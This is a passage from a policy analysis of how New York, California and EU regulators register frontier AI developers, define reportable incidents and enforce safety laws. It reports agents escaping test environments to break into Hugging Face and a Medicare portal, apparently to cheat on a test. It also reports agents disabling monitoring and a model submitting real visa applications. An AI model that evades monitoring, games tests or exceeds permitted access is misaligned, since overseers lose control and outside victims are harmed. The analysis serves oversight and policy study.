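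This arrangement protects the office from some of the pressure that an industry-funded body would face. Developers that want to operate in New York can't withhold the money when they dislike a decision. If one of five developers left the state, each of the other four would owe $2.6 million instead of $2.1 million. They would have good reason to complain about the office's spending, but they couldn't cut it.

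The assessments also make it easier for legislators to agree to a larger office, because developers pay for it instead of taxpayers. California pays for its SB 53 posts from the state's general fund, where they compete with the state's other spending. But New York's legislature presumably still decides how much DIGIT may spend, so it could keep the office small anyway. DIGIT also has to find experts who will work for a state salary, even though it can charge developers for the cost of employing them.

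## What a register of developers tells a regulator

DIGIT can bill a developer for supervision only if it knows the developer exists, which it can learn from a register. The register also helps a small office keep track of whom to write to at each company and when the company's next document is due, so officials can notice when one doesn't arrive.

Cal OES has no register of developers. If four companies sent it quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, its records wouldn't show whether a fifth company owed one. Officials would have to work out which developers the law covers from news reports and company websites. That isn't much work while there are only a handful, but they would have to remember to repeat it as new companies grow.

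A regulator can't find every missing filing by checking a register. The quarterly summary has a due date, so the regulator can tell when one is missing. But incident reports have no due date, and a company that has filed none may have had no incidents.

### New York's register

DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect. The National Law Review explains that a company first sets up access to the portal and confirms that the person filing may act for it. The company then submits its disclosure statement.

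Much of the statement concerns ownership. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a privately held developer to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50 percent or more. A developer that had named several investors could therefore name none after going public, though federal securities rules would still require its larger shareholders to disclose their stakes.

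One of the three contacts in the statement is responsible for receiving officials' questions. This could save DIGIT hours in an emergency, although the law doesn't require any of the three to be senior or to understand the models.

The developer must renew the statement at least every two years, and sooner if a frontier model changes owners. The law's list of what the statement must contain doesn't include the developer's models, so DIGIT might learn that a model it had no record of had changed hands. The office can fix this without new legislation because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". It could ask each company to list its frontier models and say how much computing power it used to train them.

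After registering, companies file quarterly summaries. The summary for the first quarter of 2027 is due by April 30, unless DIGIT has agreed to another schedule. On May 1, one official could compare the summaries received with the list of registered companies and write to any that had missed the deadline.

DIGIT's duty to publish the list, without the contact details, also starts on January 1. Infobae (2026) and The Paypers name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register, but neither says whether either company has done so. Once the list is public, competitors, journalists and former employees can look for missing names at no cost to DIGIT.

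An entry on the list is not evidence that a company's models are safe, because a developer could complete the statement accurately without having tested anything. Customers may still mistake registration for approval. The US Food and Drug Administration has had this problem with medical devices, and its rules treat as misleading any suggestion that registering a device amounts to official approval. New York has no such rule for AI, but it forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer that advertised its registration as proof of safety might violate that prohibition.

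### Developers classify themselves

The law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes the New York law as having two tiers, of which only the upper tier registers. Each company determines its own tier. The National Law Review advises companies to write a "coverage memorandum" that records their assumptions about computing power, their revenue including affiliates, and their links to New York, but the law doesn't require them to send it to DIGIT. A company that decides it is below either threshold files no disclosure statement, so officials never see the calculation they would most want to check.

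The calculation usually starts with a rule of thumb. When a model processes a token during training, each of its parameters, or weights, takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 800 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × (8 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4 percent below New York's threshold of 10^26. The developer then improves the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers totaling 700 billion tokens and learns from scores on them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes another six.

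| Stage | Tokens | Operations per parameter per token | Operations added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 20 trillion | 6 | 9.60 × 10^25 | 9.60 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning: learning from the answers | 700 billion | 6 | 0.34 × 10^25 | 9.94 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning: writing the answers | 700 billion | 2 | 0.11 × 10^25 | 10.05 × 10^25 |

If the developer counts only the computing used for learning, its model stays just below the threshold. If it also counts the computing used for writing, it has a frontier model and, with enough revenue, must register. The law as amended in the New York State Senate's bill counts computing for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which most naturally includes both. But the developer is the first to decide what counts, and it may do so without telling anyone.

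Developers often train a model partly on text written by another model. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the computing power used to produce that text, while New York's definition doesn't mention it. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those belong in the formula. If the model in the example used a quarter of its parameters for each token, its original training would have taken 2.4 × 10^25 operations. An outsider who knew only the model's full size would overestimate the total by a factor of four.

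The revenue test is easier to apply, but it leaves gaps. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has no revenue doesn't have to register, however powerful its model, though it must still report critical safety incidents. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer that earned $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not have to register until 2028.

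Self-classification is a weakness mainly with newcomers and with companies that modify other people's models, which are the developers a small office is least likely to know about already. It is much less of a problem with OpenAI or Anthropic, whose revenues are far above the threshold and whose models are well known.

### The EU's notice for each model

The EU registers models instead of companies, and its rules depend less on the developer's own count. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion for systemic risk or learning that it will meet it. The model in the example would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 2.1 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of the way through its original training. Developers reserve computing power in advance, so the provider would normally know before training began that the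 model would pass the threshold, and the AI Office could hear about it months before its release.

A provider can argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification, and the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can consider the model's size, abilities and number of users. For example, a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The AI Office could therefore include a widely used model without proving how much computing power went into it. New York's definition uses only computing power and revenue, so a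 developer just below either threshold is outside the register whatever its model can do.

Companies that modify someone else's model are harder to classify. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a company generally counts as a provider if it uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training did. New York's law counts the computing power used for the original training and for any modifications "the developer applies", but it is unclear whether a company that adds a little training to another firm's model must count the original training too. If so, a company could become a frontier developer by using less than 1 percent of the computing power that the law specifies.

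### Finding a developer that did not register

DIGIT could begin by comparing its list with other public sources. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and California law requires developers to publish their frameworks on their websites. DIGIT should write to any company that has a model on the Commission's list or a published framework but is missing from its own list. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the Commission's list should include nearly every frontier model on sale in Europe.

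For a company on neither list, officials could estimate the computing power from its hardware. Suppose they learn that it ran 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but training runs often achieve only 30 to 50 percent of that. The total is therefore between 7.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The estimate would justify asking the company for its records, but it wouldn't prove that the company had to register.

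Employees know more about a developer than outsiders can estimate. The New York Attorney General's office has encouraged people in the industry to come forward as whistleblowers, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Members of the public can also report suspected incidents to DIGIT, and a report might involve a company that officials had never heard of. The state can penalize a developer that fails to register, though a spokesperson wouldn't tell reporters how it would do so.

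New York's testing center is less likely to find a hidden developer. More than 80 scientists will contribute to its work, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. A company that trains a model for its own use, or for a few private clients, might leave no public trace. Its staff and whoever supplied its computers would be the most likely to know about the model.

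### The federal reporting order of 2023

The US government once planned to ask the owners of those computers. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to demand information from AI companies. Anyone training or intending to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

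The order also required anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second to report its location and computing power. A cluster of that size running at 40 percent of its capacity would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Any company that reported a cluster but no model would have been an obvious company to question. Owners could have hidden their clusters too, but a building full of chips is harder to hide than a calculation because it uses a lot of electricity and somebody has to sell the chips.

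In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter, including companies' plans for the next six months. It expected at most 15 companies to file. The department never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The states later adopted the same threshold for models, but New York's register includes nothing like the reports on clusters.

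### Registers of models

Some researchers have proposed registers that would hold much more information. Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly argued for a national register in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), two years before Cuéllar co-led the California report. McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and Hadfield developed the idea in *AI Model Registries* (2024), proposing that developers record each model's architecture and size, and the data and computing power used to train it.

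With those details, an official could redo the calculation in the table in a few minutes and ask about any step that looked wrong. The official would still rely on the developer's figures, but a company that wanted to understate its total would have to falsify several numbers that ought to agree with one another. But a detailed register would interest thieves and foreign governments, so DIGIT would need to protect it much better than a list of names and addresses.

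A fuller entry still doesn't show that a model is safe. China goes further by making tests part of the filing. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilize people. The rules have no compute threshold, so many more companies have to file than under the American laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had listed 302 services by the end of 2024.

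A technical standard from that year, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, set out how companies should test their services. A company had to write at least 2,000 test questions and try its model on a random sample of at least 1,000. At least 90 percent of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. A national standard with much the same approach replaced it in November 2025.

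Officials do some testing themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the regulator's local offices were asking companies' models batches of questions and reviewing the models' training data. Standard questions make such testing practical because an official can judge many of the answers without knowing how to build a model.

But the Chinese tests mostly cover what a model will say, and political content is prominent among the risks they include. A high score wouldn't show whether the model could break into a computer network or evade its developer's monitoring, the sorts of danger the American laws address. Tests for those dangers take longer and need experts who are harder to find. The Chinese rules also exempt models that a company hasn't offered to the public, so a developer could use a powerful model internally without filing anything under them.

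## Whether developers' reports cover the incidents that matter

An unreleased model can still cause trouble outside the company that built it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, when its AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. OpenAI is a large frontier developer under SB 53, but California officials said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

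### How the laws define an incident

Most of California's definition of a reportable incident depends on harm that has already happened. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, while the EU's covers a wider range of harms. The table compares the definitions, using that paper's account of the EU's and the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

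| Event | "Critical safety incident" in the three states | "Serious incident" in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | Only if death or bodily injury results | Only if it leads to a harm listed below or counts as a cybersecurity breach |
| The developer loses control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | As above |
| A model causes death or injury in some other way | Only as part of a catastrophe | Yes |
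| A model disrupts critical infrastructure or seriously harms property | Only as part of a catastrophe | Yes |
| A model's use infringes fundamental rights | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity breach | Only if it leads to a harm listed above | Yes, according to Commission guidance that isn't binding |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it | Not by itself |

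A catastrophe here is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

The state definition has some odd results. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of OpenAI's best unreleased model, OpenAI wouldn't have to report it to California unless someone was hurt as a result. If a user died after following a chatbot's medical advice, the developer probably wouldn't have to report that either, because it hadn't lost control of the model. The EU definition could well cover the death.

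Only the clause on deception applies even if no harm has occurred. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) omits this clause and describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialized.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident and coverage in Fortune, the attack ran from July 11 to 13, Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI announced this the next day. KTVU reported that, according to OpenAI, the agents had been looking for information to help them cheat on the test.

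California's clauses on model weights and loss of control apply only when there is physical harm, and no account of the attack mentions an injury. Neither clause therefore covers the attack, although OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents.

The agents' conduct fits the clause on catastrophes well, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the damage would also have had to exceed $1 billion, and there is no sign that it came close.

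The clause on deceiving the developer is the hardest to rule out. Agents that leave a closed test environment certainly got around a control. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably doesn't apply. An official would still have to decide whether the agents deceived OpenAI or exploited a weakness it had missed, and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's conclusion implies that at least one of these elements was missing.

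A less famous case may better fit the clause about deceiving the developer. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Suppressing an alert looks much more like deception than escaping through a software flaw does. California keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

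If the Hugging Face break-in had qualified, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report it, but the company disclosed it publicly two weeks before the deadline. A duty to report would have mattered more if the victim hadn't noticed the attack or if the developer had been less willing to discuss it.

California eventually learned much more. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued the company on November 16, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. According to his complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are incidents that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most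 of them, since few if any seem to have caused the harm that makes an incident reportable.

### What European law required

EU law had required providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents since August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't yet enforce that duty when the agents attacked Hugging Face. Lawyers disagree about whether the attack counted as a serious incident. Nobody died, and a platform for sharing AI models is hard to describe as critical infrastructure. It is easier to argue that the attack caused serious harm to property, because the EU definition has no equivalent of California's $1 billion minimum.

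Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes the attack. They link to Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), but according to that article's summary, OpenAI's incident was reportable and future ones may not be. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI first knew of its agents' role on July 20, its deadline under the Code would have been about July 25.

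OpenAI seems to have met that deadline. At the end of July, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. OpenAI announced its incident on July 21, so it must have told the Commission by then.

It is less clear whether this was a serious-incident report or a voluntary briefing. The newspaper reports that both companies briefed the regulators voluntarily, but its quotes from the official don't include that word. The distinction matters because a company that files a serious-incident report accepts that the law covers the event, while one that briefs regulators as a courtesy can decide not to do so after the next incident.

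On August 29 the EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about the safety and security of models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission didn't name the recipients. In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests because the office considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). These were probably the August 29 requests, since the subjects match.

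Fischer and Presta call this request for information the opening of an investigation, which is a little strong, since such a request comes before any formal proceedings. Even so, the AI Office had heard from OpenAI directly and could ask follow-up questions under a law on AI. In California, the follow-up came from the Attorney General, who relied on much older and more general laws.

### The Australian Medicare case

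OpenAI was much slower to tell the Australian government about a break-in of its own.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 18 | An OpenAI agent gains access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme |
| August | OpenAI becomes aware of the access |
| September 10 | OpenAI tells the Australian government |

Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited about a month after its discovery, then emailed an inbox for the general public. OpenAI later apologized and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish an internal investigation.

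The government learned of the agent's access 84 days after it began. OpenAI itself did not know for at least the first 44 days, and a deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the time after that. Under New York's 72-hour rule, a regulator might have learned of the access about four weeks earlier, but it would still have gone unnoticed for most of the summer.

No AI law clearly required OpenAI to report the case. The case involved no known injury or billion-dollar loss that would make it a critical safety incident in California, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. The EU duty is uncertain for the same reasons as in the Hugging Face case. Australia's privacy law puts the duty to notify people of data breaches on the organization that holds the data, not on the intruder.

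Even a timely report under one of the AI laws might not have helped Australia, because it would have gone to officials in California or the EU. SB 53's list of bodies that may receive copies of a report doesn't include foreign governments or hacked companies. The law also doesn't require the developer to warn the victim, unless the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury and the victim is the appropriate authority to notify.

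### Four reasons an incident goes unreported

A regulator might not hear about an incident because the law doesn't cover it, or because the developer doesn't notice it, decides that it doesn't qualify, or hides it. Several known cases have more than one of these explanations.

| Reason | Known cases | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the definition | Hugging Face, in California; Medicare; probably the break-ins by Anthropic's and Google's models and Anthropic's visa applications | A wider definition |
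| Not noticed by the developer | Hugging Face, until July 20; Medicare, until August; similar incidents that other developers found later | A duty to monitor and keep records |
| Judged not to qualify | None confirmed; the OpenAI agents that disabled monitoring are a possible case | A clearer definition, or a duty to report doubtful cases |
| Concealed | None confirmed | Whistleblowers, inspections and penalties |

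Most of the known cases fall outside the definition. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations during cybersecurity tests, after a mistake left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside lab. Neither case seems to have involved the kind of harm that makes an incident reportable under the state laws.

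Some incidents would be hard to fit into any definition. Between May and August, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Nobody processed them, and the department said the model hadn't compromised the department's systems. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

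Incidents that nobody notices may be more common than this list suggests. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that once OpenAI's case was known, other companies soon found similar incidents that nobody had "previously discovered or disclosed". If one alarming news story led companies to find incidents in their own records, they had not been looking hard enough before. The phrase could also cover incidents that a company knew about but kept to itself.

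Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment before they attacked Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A company that missed the signs would not yet have to file a report with California. Proof that OpenAI saw and dismissed them would weaken its excuse for not reporting, provided that the event qualified as reportable.

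There is no confirmed case of a developer hiding an incident that it had to report. Google comes closest to looking secretive. It told the public about Gemini's break-ins nearly two months after they happened, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, but keeping quiet in public isn't the same as breaking a reporting law. Bonta says the state doesn't know how many violations there were because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", but no court has yet ruled on that claim. The absence of confirmed cases is only weak evidence of honesty, because any incident a developer successfully hid would not be among them.

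All four reasons depend on a frontier developer being involved. Matias and Zhang point to a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available AI models, small enough to run locally, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with models below the frontier threshold but doesn't require them to. If somebody released such a worm using a freely downloaded model, the model's developer might not know about it anyway.

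### Proposals to widen SB 53

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed. It wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) calls OpenAI the first major AI company to request changes to the law.

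The request is narrower than it sounds, because OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That definition covers the attack on Hugging Face and probably the Medicare case, since Bonta's complaint mentions non-public data from Australian government websites. It wouldn't cover the visa applications, which required no break-in, or agents that switch off OpenAI's own monitoring, which involve no third party. Because the definition says "could", it would include some failed attempts.

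SB 53 doesn't exempt an incident just because it happens inside the company, and its reporting form includes a question about whether the event involved internal use. But the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model partway through its training might not count yet. Extending the law to training would cover such models, but Hugging Face's case would still have gone unreported unless the harm requirement also changed.

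*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organization GovAI, goes further. It recommends that developers report near misses as well as incidents, including those in training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and better ways to tell whose agent did something. The last of these would have helped Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI recognized the agents as its own. To encourage early and candid reports, the brief suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which give companies some legal protection for what they disclose.

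On September 18, California Governor Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend, among other things, how to extend mandatory reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", Jefferson Public Radio reported. SB 1047, a bill he vetoed in 2024, would have required reports of some incidents that increased the risk of severe harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho's newspaper that Newsom should have accepted the earlier version.

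California's recommendations, published on November 18, would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also protect contractors and former employees who report dangers, which could reveal some incidents that a company had missed or hidden. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that the state would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown.

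Five days later Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). He was considering a special session but wanted legislative leaders to agree first (Focal News, *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). Legislators could not introduce new bills until December 7, so SB 53's definition still stood at the start of the month.

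In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing the reporting process, Hoefer writes. A company that ignored the task force would risk angering the White House, but no federal statute clearly requires it to report.

### How many reports a small office could handle

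The main argument for a high threshold is that a small office could miss a grave incident among hundreds of trivial ones. A developer might even exploit this by filing so many minor reports that officials have no time for the one it wants them to overlook. A threshold based on deaths and injuries is also easier to apply than a phrase like "near miss", which could cover anything from a model that almost stole a password to one that tried to open a blocked website.

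The workload would depend mainly on what officials did with each report. Suppose five developers each had 80 losses of control in a year. That is roughly the number OpenAI told the Attorney General about, though his figure may not cover exactly a year. Cal OES would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week. At 15 minutes each, its two proposed staff could read them all in 100 hours. Investigating each one for two working days would take 800 days, and two people together work only about 450 days a year.

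The office could investigate only the reports that looked serious. Suppose four of the 400 are grave, and staff reading quickly pick out 90 percent of the grave ones but also wrongly flag 10 percent of the others. The office would then spend 86 working days investigating about 43 reports, and on average it would miss 0.4 of the four grave incidents. Under the present threshold, it might never receive any of the four reports unless the incidents had already killed or injured someone.

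The same office would struggle to handle 4,000 reports. If 10 percent were false alarms, it would have about 400 of them to investigate, which would take roughly 800 working days. The objection is therefore persuasive against a rule that makes companies report every odd thing an agent does. A wider definition would also give companies a stronger incentive not to look for incidents.

This high threshold fits poorly with SB 53's findings, which say that timely reports should keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". In the September 2025 amendments, legislators narrowed parts of the incident definition to actual harm, so it leaves out most of the emerging risks that became public in 2026. The first yearly report from Cal OES may summarize very few incidents, even though AI agents repeatedly broke into other organizations' systems over the preceding year.

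California could avoid most of the flood of reports by asking for less detail about minor incidents. Large developers could attach a list of near misses to the quarterly summaries they already send. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's law and the EU's Code already vary reporting deadlines by severity, so varying the detail required would extend an existing idea.

Developers should report break-ins to other organizations' systems sooner, because the victim may still be exposed. There seem to be few enough for a small office to handle. Newsom's office refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. If developers had reported 50 of these in a year and Cal OES had spent two working days on each, the total would have been 100 days, less than a quarter of its two employees' combined time.

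## What a small office can check and punish

An official who wants to investigate an incident usually has to start by asking the company for its records. If the company refuses or gives a misleading answer, the consequences depend on where the official works. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, test the model, order changes and impose a fine. In California, Cal OES can read the reports it receives, but only the Attorney General can seek a penalty in court.

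### From a letter to a fine

If its informal dialogue with a developer doesn't settle a matter, the AI Office has four formal powers.

The office can first request information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company can have its lawyers write the reply but remains responsible for what they write.

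This power suits a small office because the company has to find and organize the evidence. But the office has to know what to ask for. If it asks for a list of "incidents", the company may truthfully list only the events it chose to call incidents.

Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model when the company's answers aren't enough or when the office's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. Christoph explains that officials can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API (the interface that other software uses to send requests to a model) or other technical means. They would still have to request the logs under Article 91 for evidence of what an agent did inside the company last July.

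The office can appoint experts from its 60-member Scientific Panel to carry out an evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information it needs for its own work, so a specialist who notices a gap can raise it without waiting for an official to notice. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026). If each member gave the office five days a year, it would gain 300 working days, about as many as one and a third full-time officials work. The panel therefore gives the office access to a much wider range of expertise but probably adds little working time.

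Under Article 93, the office can require a company to comply with the law or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can make the company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The company can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding before it closes the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behavior. A settlement would spare a small staff years of litigation, but somebody has to check that the company keeps its promise. A specific promise, such as keeping logs for two years, is much easier to check than a vague one, such as a promise to "strengthen monitoring".

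Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million. The 3 percent limit also applies to ignoring a request or refusing access to a model, so the 1 percent maximum that Christoph gives for those failures appears to be a mistake.

### The first requests for information

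The office first used these powers about three weeks after it received them. Mätzler dates the requests to August 24, 2026, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer who represents AI providers, so he may have seen the letters. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the requests on August 26, so Mondaq's date of August 29 is probably wrong.

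The Commission said on September 1 that it had written to more than 30 AI companies, as reported in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Euractiv reports that the Commission asked these companies about copyright because they hadn't published a summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. It sent questions about safety only to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice president responsible for technology, said the office had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

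In its safety questions, the office asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models and how they monitor models after release. It also asked how much access outside evaluators receive and what developers do with those evaluators' recommendations.

Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Companies are legally required to answer, but Euractiv explains that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for silence. A company can therefore gain some time by not replying, at less risk than by sending a misleading reply.

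In early November Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that companies had answered the first requests and the office was still analyzing the replies. She said the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on November 6, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

The new questions were about the companies' escaped agents. According to a Commission spokesperson's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

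Virkkunen told the journalists that companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the office lacked an overall picture. The companies didn't always know what their own agents had been doing, and the office had learned of some cases from the press. Her answer suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic treated at least some of the summer's break-ins as reportable, although earlier accounts described voluntary briefings.

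The companies could still argue that the AI Act doesn't cover a model they are only testing, and some lawyers agree. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). People familiar with the Commission's plans suggested instead that the incidents could show a failure to assess the risks of internal research, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Either argument could end up in court, and the office's lawyers might spend a long time on whether the Act applies before they examined what the companies did.

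### How much one specialist has to read

The replies are confidential, so outsiders can only estimate how much work they create. Suppose six developers answered the safety questions, and 20 of the about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit are specialists who can read the answers. Suppose also that one specialist reads each page, at 10 pages an hour.

| Pages from each developer | Total pages | Pages per specialist | Reading time per specialist |
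|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3,000 | 150 | 15 hours |
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 600 | 60 hours, or a week and a half |
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 3,000 | 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks |

The specialists can't divide the pages this evenly. If a third of the 12,000 pages in the middle case were about cybersecurity and only four of the 20 specialists understood it well, those four would each have 1,000 pages to read. That would take them two and a half weeks of full-time reading. A company that wanted to slow the office down could send more pages than the office asked for.

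A small office can reduce its workload by asking narrow questions. It could ask each company for a table of every occasion since January when an agent reached a computer outside its test environment, with the date and how the company found out. Each table might be only a few pages long. This request would also be harder to evade than a question about "incidents", because the company would have less room to decide what counts.

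Officials could then choose ten entries at random and ask for the logs. If the company had misdescribed one entry in ten, the officials would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one error. This would make it risky for the company to play down incidents in the table, though it wouldn't reveal any the company had left out. A few people who knew how to read the logs could do this in a week or two.

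Several European campaign groups want the EU to do much more checking of this kind. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to become able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines if necessary.

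### Who can punish a developer in the United States

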